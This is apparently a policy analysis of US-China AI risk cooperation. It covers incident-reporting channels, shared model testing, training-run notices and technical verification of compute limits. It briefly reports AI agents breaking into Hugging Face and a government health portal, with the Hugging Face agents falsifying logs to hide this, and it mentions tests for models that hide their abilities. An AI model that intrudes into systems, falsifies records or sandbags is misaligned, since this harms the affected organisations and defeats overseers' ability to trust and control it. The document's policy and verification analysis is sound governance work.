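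The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the choice of test matters. According to Reuters, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo's test would have required notifying China. The stricter tests probably would not have, even though the break-in revealed more about loss of control than many destructive accidents would.

A low reporting threshold would produce many notices, some of them embarrassing, while a high one could leave the channel unused for years. One solution is to separate emergencies from routine exchange. Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), similarly distinguish continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency messages partly to keep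 the staff in practice.

Existing hotlines between the American and Chinese governments have a poor record. China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice, and China did not use it during the balloon dispute of 2023. Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilians should run the new channel, because China tends to suspend military contacts when relations are bad. They suggest the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who understand AI models.

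The September agreement instead placed the dialogue under Bessent and He. Both have their presidents' attention and meet often, which helps get an agreement signed, but neither leads an agency that could interpret an urgent technical report at any hour. Trade disputes could also interrupt the contacts, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The governments could reduce this risk by giving a small technical team on each side standing permission to send and answer notices without asking the trade negotiators.

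Protecting sensitive information is probably the hardest part. A useful warning might have to describe the software flaw the agents were exploiting, and the recipient could then use the same flaw for its own attacks. A rival that received a report of stolen model weights would learn that there was a copy to look for. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the governments handle such information.

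Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts about the incident, excluding intelligence and accusations. A standard form would help, because officials could decide calmly, before an incident, what each field may contain. In some cases the sender could explain how to block the agents without revealing how they got in.

They would also keep the channel voluntary and leave attacks by governments to other mechanisms. These limits make the channel easier to accept, but nobody may know in the first hours whether an attack was an accident. A government that had ordered one could use the channel to claim that its AI agents had escaped. The channel would therefore work best for incidents both governments want to contain, such as theft by criminals, and would reveal little about anything one of them wanted to hide.

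Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add joint consultation and review after each incident, which might expose some false accounts. They cite as precedent the regular meetings where the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea, and conclude from them that such contacts can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful.

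### Tests, training runs and data centres

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). CAISI could do this for the United States. Its Chinese partner could be the China AI Safety and Development Association, the subject of Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Cooperating on tests is more demanding for governments than reporting accidents, because they would have to discuss what worries them about models that still work as intended.

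Testers can share methods without sharing results, and some methods are safer to share than others. A test of whether a model hides its abilities from examiners would help both countries without helping either build a weapon. A detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen might guide someone trying to build one. GCSP expects governments to keep some tests secret while scientists standardise others for open use.

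Common tests would be very important for a later limit. If the two countries wanted to forbid models that can automate AI research, each would need to know that the other's laboratories measured that ability in the same way. Developing such a test might take years, but it would not commit either government to the ban.

The fourth step, advance notice of large training runs, comes from the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, which would also require notice of major deployments. The aim is to keep either country from mistaking rapid progress for preparation to attack. A notice might give the start date, location and expected FLOP.

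How much warning this gives depends on the number of chips. Take a run as large as Grok 4's, at perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their top speed. It would last

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly five months. On a million H100s it would take about two weeks. As clusters grow, a notice sent on the first day becomes less useful, so the governments would need to require it some time before the start.

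Washington could not reliably promise such notices today, because no American law requires companies to announce a training run before they begin it. Companies would also object that Chinese competitors could use the notices to predict when the next American model will be released. The notices might also intensify the race they were meant to calm, because a government that learns of a rival's enormous training run may respond by ordering a larger one.

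Deciding what counts as one training run is also difficult, because post-training often comes in repeated rounds and developers may not know in advance how much compute they will use in total. A rule could require a new notice each time a model's total passed another agreed amount, though a company could still restart the count by describing an improved model as a new one.

Exchanging the locations of large data centres would go furthest of the five steps. Barnett recommends it, along with updates on what each country's unreleased models can do. These exchanges would help each government prepare for verification and judge whether the other was getting close to building a dangerous model.

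A list would reveal little about the very largest sites, since satellites can already see them. Its main value would come from comparing it with what intelligence agencies already know. If China declared forty sites and American intelligence knew of forty-three, Washington could ask about the missing three. If the lists kept matching what the agencies found independently, each government would have some reason to trust the entries it could not check. The exchange would also show both governments how complete their own records were. The American government would have to build its register before the exchange could happen.

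Military planners will dislike this step most. A list of data centres could help an adversary choose targets for bombing or sabotage, since an adversary that already knows where a building is may not know how important it is. The first exchange could leave out military sites and give only the location and approximate power supply of the largest commercial ones. The information would be incomplete, but the two sides would learn how to run such an exchange before they had to rely on it.

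### Whether the relationship can bear more

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Remler warns from experience that Beijing often enters negotiations by saying it is behind and comes away with concessions. Washington now believes that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era agreement on hacking put American companies at a disadvantage.

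Events in the week of the Shenzhen meeting gave this view some support. The United States tightened its chip controls days before the presidents met, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

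Others expect small steps to lead to larger ones. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes how that might happen. Technical experts from government agencies would meet often to share information and research, without bargaining. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once a minimum of trust had returned, and talks on export controls would proceed separately. In the September article *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

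So far the two governments have not followed the Brookings plan. They gave the dialogue to their trade negotiators, who also negotiate over tariffs and chips, and chips dominated the Geneva talks.

McGuire's view fits the pace of events. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the main written result on AI was a promise to build a channel. But China's attitude to the risk seems to have changed. In 2024 its delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question. By 2026 Xi had named "technological loss of control" as a concern and raised human control of AI with Trump.

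Talks are very unlikely to have caused that change, because the two governments held no official AI dialogue between May 2024 and September 2026. Mythos is a more likely cause, at least of the renewed contacts. If that pattern holds, another alarming incident would do more to make advance notice acceptable than another round of talks would. Talks could still prepare for such an incident by settling definitions, naming contacts and drafting the forms that officials would need immediately. McGuire also thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, and he disagrees with the optimists mostly about what it will lead to.

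Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. A published definition of an incident and a named office on each side would be better evidence of progress than another promise of guardrails.

### What the United Nations and middle powers can do

The United Nations offers a wider forum with less power. Its *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025, in the same resolution that set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. Neither body can inspect data centres or give orders to companies.

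The panel could help restriction most by giving governments an account of AI's risks that they could accept without having to trust an American company or a Chinese ministry. It could, for instance, assess how much AI research is now done by models on their own. But it has no right to see unreleased models, so it would depend on what companies and governments chose to reveal. A yearly report would also be slow for a field in which a model can go out of date within months.

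The Dialogue held its first meeting in July 2026, with thousands of participants, and devoted one of its four themes to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It could develop common definitions of AI incidents, which smaller countries need because accidents in other people's systems can harm them too. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a roadmap for the yearly meetings, which might keep each one from starting afresh.

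The US would oppose a larger role for the UN. China wants the UN at the centre, but Kratsios rejects anything that resembles global control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, August 2026) found that the UN's forum was making progress even as the two countries moved apart. The UN can therefore keep most of the world talking, but it is a poor place to negotiate a training limit while the US opposes giving it a larger role.

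Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and the larger EU countries, need not wait for either. Britain has already held an AI dialogue with China, which a Foreign Ministry arms-control official co-chaired. Several middle powers could set up an incident channel among themselves, with the same form and threshold, and invite the United States and China to join later. Elmgren and Koh would begin with only the two largest powers, to keep coordination simple, but leave room for others. Starting with middle powers would take longer to reach the most important companies, but it would test the forms and train the staff.

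These countries also have some information to exchange. The European Commission receives notice of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for models on the EU market, and could agree with Britain or Japan on a common form for such notices. Malaysia and Singapore could compare records of the AI chips in their data centres, including those that Chinese companies rent. Confidentiality rules would limit what these governments could share, and American pressure might determine whether Malaysia and Singapore took part.

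Under all such arrangements, middle powers would still learn about most dangerous models late, because most frontier models are American or Chinese and the companies that build them can use them for months without releasing them abroad. But middle powers have a large market, and could require any company that sells AI there to report serious incidents promptly, wherever they happened. An American company that reported a model's escape to the British government and the EU within a day would then find it hard to justify taking two weeks to tell the US government.

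## Preparing verification before there is an agreement

Exchanging incident reports or lists of data centres requires each government to believe much of what the other tells it. A limit on training would need better evidence, but in September David Sacks said that China's promises on AI would be impossible to check, unlike Soviet promises on nuclear weapons. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't have trust and we can't verify."

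Engineers can develop verification tools before anyone negotiates an agreement. A company can let researchers attach a sensor to one of its chips without committing itself or its government to limits on training. Waiting for an agreement before starting this work could delay verification by years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, but that most of the methods needed years of research first.

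Scher and Thiergart rate dozens of methods for feasibility and estimate how long each would take to design and put in place. For the ratings, they assume that all the major powers have the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Their estimate of "under one year" for inspecting data centres counts only from when alarmed governments have decided to let inspectors in. Research can go ahead at low political will, but would probably take longer than they estimate.

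### Where the chips are

Inspectors could count chips with today's technology. Owners would declare their chips and sites, and an authority would enter them in a register. Inspectors would then visit the sites, compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register, and set up cameras and guarded exits so that nobody could secretly remove chips later. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register new chips there.

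Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share p of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 1% of the chips missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million.

This assumes that inspectors can recognise a missing chip, which can be hard. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought a smuggling case against three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the real ones, and by having one of them pose as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends that inspectors check people's credentials and confirm that the machines work.

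One proposal is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but software can now fake live video, so the inspector has to give staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack.

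An on-chip mechanism could report a chip's location without an on-site inspection. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within t seconds is at most ct/2 from the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly is not in Beijing.

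An owner can obscure a chip's location by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light, however, so an owner with a fast private line could fool a system that allows for normal delays. The owner might also take over the server, or extract the chip's key and use it to reply from another machine in a permitted place. The method also cannot locate chips stored unplugged in a warehouse, because they do not reply.

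Researchers have built a simple version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. The estimates differ mostly because Avellar and Grunewald assume the method has to stop smugglers, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume it has to stop a state that can take chips apart in its best laboratories.

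Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even a state would find it hard to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. A back door added during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Since no hardware can be completely tamper-proof, Ansari recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors could then treat a broken seal as evidence of cheating.

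### Whether the chips are training or running models

If no other verification method works, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check the power supply to confirm that they are off. The other methods let the chips continue doing permitted work.

One verification method limits the connections between chips. Inspectors would allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow links between groups. A group could still run a model for customers, because text takes up only a few bytes per word. To train a large model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, and one full exchange could come to about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Inspectors could enforce the limit with cameras and checks of the cabling, without seeing the company's code. Scher and Thiergart rate this method highly and think it would take one or two years.

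But developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across several continents, and that one project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Tighter communication limits might work for a while, but they would hinder permitted services that handle images or video.

Inspectors could also measure the electricity that chips draw. Earlier researchers used examples of training and inference to build classifiers that told the two apart with 97% or 98% accuracy, but detection fell below 50% against some disguises missing from those examples. Scher and Thiergart proposed learning the electrical signature of permitted work instead. Inspectors would briefly see the code while recording its signature, then investigate anything that later looked different.

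*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor clamped around the power cable recorded more than 23 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran it or sat idle. The monitor learned only from the declared work, which was inference and idling. It then detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

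The result is encouraging, but a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need to combine readings from many chips or look only for patterns that persist. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade it.

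Monitoring is most vulnerable during the first recording, when inspectors sample declared work to set the alarm. Kimpson mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples of declared work used for this. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could do the same by secretly training a model during the recording, so inspectors need to see the code at that stage.

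Another approach checks the developer's own records. The developer saves copies of a model's weights during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors rerun a few stretches of the training on a small cluster and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. To stop a developer from passing off one large training run as several small ones, inspectors can require each run to start from random weights they can reproduce. It is unclear whether a developer could still forge a convincing record. The cluster must also contain no back doors and leak no secrets, and both governments have to believe this. Scher and Thiergart think setting up such a facility could take one to six years.

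*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed to support such checks. It sits on the cables into a data centre and computes hashes of all the data that passes. These are short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility for checking. By the sampling formula above, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand.

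Light splitters in the cables let the operator see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device is meant to stop anyone from sending the results of secret training out through the cables. It does not prevent the training itself, and it would be useless if an employee could carry the results out on a drive.

The most ambitious methods put a monitor inside the chip or right beside it. In one design, a small secure processor sits next to each AI chip in a sealed box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or block the chip from joining a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding these boxes to existing chips would take one to three years, and putting equivalent features in new chips would take two to five. Many governments would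 object to any version that let a foreign authority switch off their chips, but would more readily accept one that only reported the chips' activity.

### Whether someone has hidden chips or a project

None of these checks work at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) ask how small such a site must be to escape detection. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

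Power companies' records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, although it may come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. A hundred chips are hard to spot this way because millions of ordinary businesses each use as much electricity. A government can also hide a larger site, for example underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

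Sales records help put an upper limit on how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is still enough for several very large hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow chips from the factory, because a government that has lost track of them may never find the building they are in.

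People may reveal a secret project that satellites miss, because it needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom could talk to a foreign government or an inspector. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of revealing the project in a year. If a thousand people know, it will almost certainly come out within the year, but if only fifty do, the chance is about 22%. In practice these chances are not independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too.

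Inspectors can also interview researchers separately and compare their accounts of their work. A well-rehearsed group can pass such interviews. Scher and Thiergart would also track where the relatively few leading experts work. If a well-known training specialist stopped publishing and moved to a remote province, inspectors could ask to meet that person. This works less well as AI systems do more of the research.

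Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it concentrated on routine checks of particular facilities. The agency learned not to look only at declared sites and began to draw on a much wider range of information about each country.

### Which methods are ready

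The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the main methods, assuming very high political will. The methods at the top use existing technology, and those further down need new equipment or research.

| Method | Feasibility | Time | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips | High | Under 1 year | Honest owners or good sales records |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year | Permission to enter |
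| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | Follow-up on the ground |
| Informants and interviews | High | Under 1 year | People willing to talk |
| Power signatures | High | Under 2 years | Mass-produced sensors and large tests |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | Tests against new training methods |
| Location from response times | High | 2–4 years | Keys that a state cannot extract |
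| Chips that can only run models | Medium | 1–4 years | A design that nobody can adapt for training |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years | A cluster that both sides trust |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Tamper-proof boxes and mass production |
| Software that blocks training operations | Low | 2–15 years | Possibly a breakthrough |

Three later surveys broadly agree on what is ready, but draw different conclusions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, so using several would compensate for the weaknesses of any one. For example, if three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation,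 at least one would catch it 94% of the time. The last three layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The first three can probably be evaded until engineers have done much more research and testing.

Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms is more pessimistic. It finds that the ones a treaty would most need, such as a tamper-resistant counter of each chip's operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started now, the features would be common between 2032 and 2034, which would be too late if AI research is fully automated by 2028. But Ansari looks mainly at hardware, and governments that admitted inspectors could do without much of this hardware.

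Koopmanschap and Barten instead sort the policies in eight proposals by whether they stop violations at monitored sites, bring new chips under monitoring or find hidden sites. They consider the first two goals achievable even without new hardware, because inspectors with full access can cut a building's power and only a handful of chip factories matter. They worry most about hidden sites, which receive less attention in the proposals. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

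Scher and Thiergart's explanation, that access can often substitute for technology, fits all this evidence best. An inspector who can enter a building and read the code needs few special devices. Governments have been least willing to grant that kind of access, so better technology would make verification easier for them to accept.

### Could anyone check China's promises?

Sacks is right that the United States could not currently verify a Chinese promise to limit AI training. American inspectors cannot enter Chinese data centres, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model.

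His claim is too strong if it means that verification is impossible in principle. If China admitted inspectors, they could count the chips at declared sites and confirm that some were off within about a year. Within about two years, they could probably check, at least roughly, whether the others were being used for training. If China refused to admit inspectors, the United States would learn that before it gave anything up, and could decline to sign.

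Hidden sites are the best argument for Sacks's position. China already has smuggled chips and is building its own chip industry, so inspectors could not rely on comparing Nvidia's sales records with the chips they found. No current method could assure the United States that China had no secret cluster of 10,000 chips. China would have the same problem with the United States, which has more chips and more places to put them. Whether such a cluster matters depends on what the two countries have promised.

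### How much assurance a limit needs

If China hid 10,000 H100s and ran them at 40% of their top speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about three days. Reaching the looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* would take almost eight years. A hidden cluster of this size would therefore defeat the stricter limit but hardly affect the looser one. Even 100,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give informants and intelligence agencies some time to notice.

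The same is true at declared sites. Inspectors must show that the chip-hours they cannot account for would not be enough for a forbidden training run. If N chips each perform r operations a second for T seconds, the share that can safely remain unexplained is

L / (N × r × T),

where L is the training limit. For a site with 100,000 H100s over a year, again at 40% of top speed, the share is 79% if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 0.08% if it is 10²⁴. A rough monitor could enforce the higher limit. The lower one would require inspectors to explain almost everything the chips did. A country with ten such sites could combine them, and inspectors would then have to account for about 92% of the work even under the higher limit.

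But a loose limit soon becomes harder to check. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of ten each year. At that rate, after about 11 months of progress, 10,000 hidden chips could spend a year training a model that matches one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today.

Governments also need more assurance when successful cheating would bring a bigger reward. Suppose the penalty for being caught equals the gain from successful cheating. A government should then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above 50%. If success would bring a decisive military advantage worth twenty times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 95%. A one-year cap on the largest training runs is closer to the first case, while a halt lasting decades is closer to the second because a secret project could pull far ahead of countries that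 had stopped.

Inspectors also have to catch a violation early enough for the other government to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader, but two years later it would need less than six months. Deterring such work takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause going for almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. The figures come from an invented scenario, but they show why cheap sensors could matter as much as accurate ones. They also suggest that a long pause should limit the growth of chip stocks.

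### A pilot at low will

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes in which one team tries to beat the monitors. The United States and China could run one together without accepting any limit:

1. Each government chooses a commercial site with a few hundred chips it already has and gives it openly published models to run, so that no secret weights or military work are at risk.
2. The operator declares the chips and what they will do. Visiting inspectors count them, have staff switch on a random sample, and install power sensors and a network tap.
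3. The inspectors record the electrical signature of the declared work while they can see the code. They then run some known training to make sure that the alarm goes off.
4. For several months the host's engineers try to hide training runs and swap real chips for dummies, at times the inspectors don't know.
5. The two teams publish how much cheating they caught, how long it took and how many false alarms they investigated.

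The equipment need not cost much. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. Kimpson's sensor works without changes to the chip. Security might be the most expensive part, since each government would suspect the other of using its equipment to spy. Using published designs and letting the host country take apart a random sample of the devices would help.

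A pilot like this would not show whether anyone can find a hidden site. Each government could test that separately by hiding a container of chips on its own territory and asking its intelligence agency to find it. Leaders could keep the results secret and still use them to judge how strict a limit they could hope to verify.

A joint pilot would teach China something about how to beat the monitors, and some officials will object to it for that reason. Both governments should keep their intelligence methods out of the pilot. But China would get the chance to study the sensors anyway, because inspectors would have to use them openly under any real agreement. It is better to discover that a sensor can be fooled during a pilot, when nobody's security depends on it.

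Either government could also start alone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to trial verification, for example by asking chip owners in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to return a random sample of chips for inspection. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote in September that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules also bind its own companies. The US government could partly address this by running the first test at an American data centre and inviting Chinese observers once the equipment worked.

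## Binding limits short of a treaty, when will is moderate

A government can limit its own companies without foreign inspectors. When political will is moderate, at least one leading government accepts that such limits will put it at some disadvantage, but neither the United States nor China lets the other's inspectors into its data centres. A limit then lasts only until the government that imposed it decides that a rival it cannot inspect has advanced too far. The United States leads China by roughly six to nine months, so its choice is largely about how to use that lead.

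No leading government had shown this much political will by December 2026, but American companies, researchers and members of Congress had worked out several limits in some detail. The best-known plan came from the head of a company that the limits would bind.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In the September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their safety would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can do both, which gives researchers something to do with extra time. The essay proposes three steps, not necessarily in this order:

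1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its systems much like an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, as bank supervisors do when they work inside a bank.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
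3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic took only the first step on its own. OpenAI promised to do the same, and since mid-October six METR researchers have had special access to new Claude models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset its client.

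Evaluators let outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they do not slow AI development themselves. The second step is for companies to make such promises to each other, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes what these might contain. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to meet agreed safety standards before its developer developed it further. Companies might also limit the compute they use, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI.

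The companies' leaders do not all mean the same thing by pacing. Musk endorsed the plan but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would do little about the danger Amodei puts first, AI speeding up its own development inside the companies.

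The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had already asked for less. Its 1,171 signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Some signed despite strong doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because planning would be better than panicking in a crisis. The petition is good evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit.

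### What one company will do alone

Anthropic's record suggests how far a company will restrain itself without a law. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. The new policy instead requires public safety plans and risk reports.

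Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan later signed the employees' petition, which is consistent with his earlier statement if he would accept a rule for every company but not one for Anthropic alone.

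TIME reported in February that the new policy still included a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company currently winning. That makes the first condition easier to meet, but Anthropic's leaders decide whether either condition has been met.

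On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait longer if the improvements were not ready in January. Small-scale research continued. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI had similarly paused reinforcement learning and postponed work on its next model after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

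These delays suggest that companies will sometimes slow down without a law, but they lasted weeks or months, and each company chose when to begin and can choose when to stop. The February decision is better evidence of how companies would treat a long delay, because it shows what happened to a promise that might have made Anthropic lose its position. Other companies and governments now have reason to discount any similar promise that its maker can withdraw.

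Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's help to safely agree not to build superintelligence. David Sacks argues that the two companies are the frontier, so the frontier would slow down if both of them did. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is "to agree not to build it".

### When competitors agree to slow down

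The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as a plain agreement to produce less, as illegal whatever the motive. For others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between these two tests to decide whether any pacing agreement is legal. A safety motive would not necessarily help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. Companies would face much less legal risk if they did safety research together and each set its own timetable.

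Amodei's essay suggests government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Officials of both parties are sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

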